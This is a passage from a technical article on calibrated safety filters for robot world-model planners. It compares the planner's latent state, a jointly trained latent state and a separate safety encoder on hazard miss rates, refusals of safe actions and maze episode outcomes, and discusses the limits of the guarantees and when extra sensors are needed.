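- the planner's own world model, trained without safety labels using the method of Toso and colleagues
- the same kind of world model with a safety predictor trained as part of it, an approach that SafeDreamer also uses
- a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, that works beside the unchanged world model

For each one, they trained the same small classifier on recordings of random actions, then used conformal calibration to set its threshold for a miss rate of 2%.

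| Latent state | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as intended (the two rates of 2.1% are within sampling error). But the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15.3% of the hazards that only the block caused. Its overall rate could still be 1.8% because most hazards involve walls, which the ball's position and speed help to predict. If all hazards are weighted equally, the block alone can have caused at most about 12% of them. An operator who saw only the overall rate would not know that the filter could hardly detect one kind of obstacle.

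A further test confirmed that the planner's encoder omits the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block stands, so that the same action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. With the planner's latent state, the filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the separate encoder decided correctly in both scenes for 86% of pairs, and the jointly trained one for 10%.

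Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little here. Mootz and colleagues trained this model only once, with a safety loss weight of one, so a larger weight might have worked better.

They also ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The shares of goals reached and runs stopped are based on the 109 episodes in which the block didn't cut the ball off from its goal.

| Filter reads | Goals reached | Stopped short | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
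|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and contacts fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. Total contacts were lower still, at 4%, with the filter on the planner's latent state, largely because it stopped the ball so often. The separate encoder has the advantage of interfering less. The difference in block contacts, 3% against 1%, is only a few episodes.

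The comparison isn't quite even, because in these runs the filter with the separate encoder used a classifier trained with that encoder, while the other filters used the standard classifier. Refusals depend on the classifier as well as the latent state. In the recordings, a filter given the true state, which leaves nothing out, still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder did.

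The 2% limit is a more direct calibrated guarantee about the environment than those of SLS², ACoFi and *When World Models Lie*. The labels record actual contacts, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an accurate critic or world model. It requires a backup policy that keeps a recoverable ball safe, which braking did in all 2,500 rollouts the researchers checked. The guarantee also covers only one hazardous proposal at a time. If a planner proposed ten hazards in an episode and the filter missed each independently with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one miss would be 18%.

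The guarantee applies to hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. A planner proposes different actions, and extending the bound to them remains future work. All the maze results come from one environment and one world model.

### Another encoder or another sensor?

The operator of the camera robot can use a simple test to find out whether the images lack information about the box or the encoder lost it. The robot records images with the box in place, and again from the same spot after someone has removed it. If the images differ but the latent states are almost the same, the encoder has dropped the box, and a separate safety encoder may recover it. Kim and colleagues' estimate can't distinguish the two problems on its own, because they calculate it from the features of an encoder that is already trained, so a low value could have either cause.

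A safety encoder learns only from labelled hazards. The one in the maze kept the block because its training data included collisions with blocks. If nobody has recorded a collision with a glass door, nothing in its training teaches the encoder to keep the door's faint outline, and calibration on the same recordings won't reveal the omission.

If the images are the same with and without the box, the robot needs information from somewhere else. Turning round before reversing might be enough if the model's memory keeps what the camera saw. Another viewpoint doesn't reveal a temperature or the contents of an opaque bottle, so for those the robot needs an infrared or touch sensor while it is working. Using that sensor only during training can teach the backup policy the right response, as it did with the wax, but the filter still has to estimate when that policy is needed. Without the sensor,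 calibration can keep collisions rare only by blocking most attempts to reverse, even when the floor behind the robot is clear.
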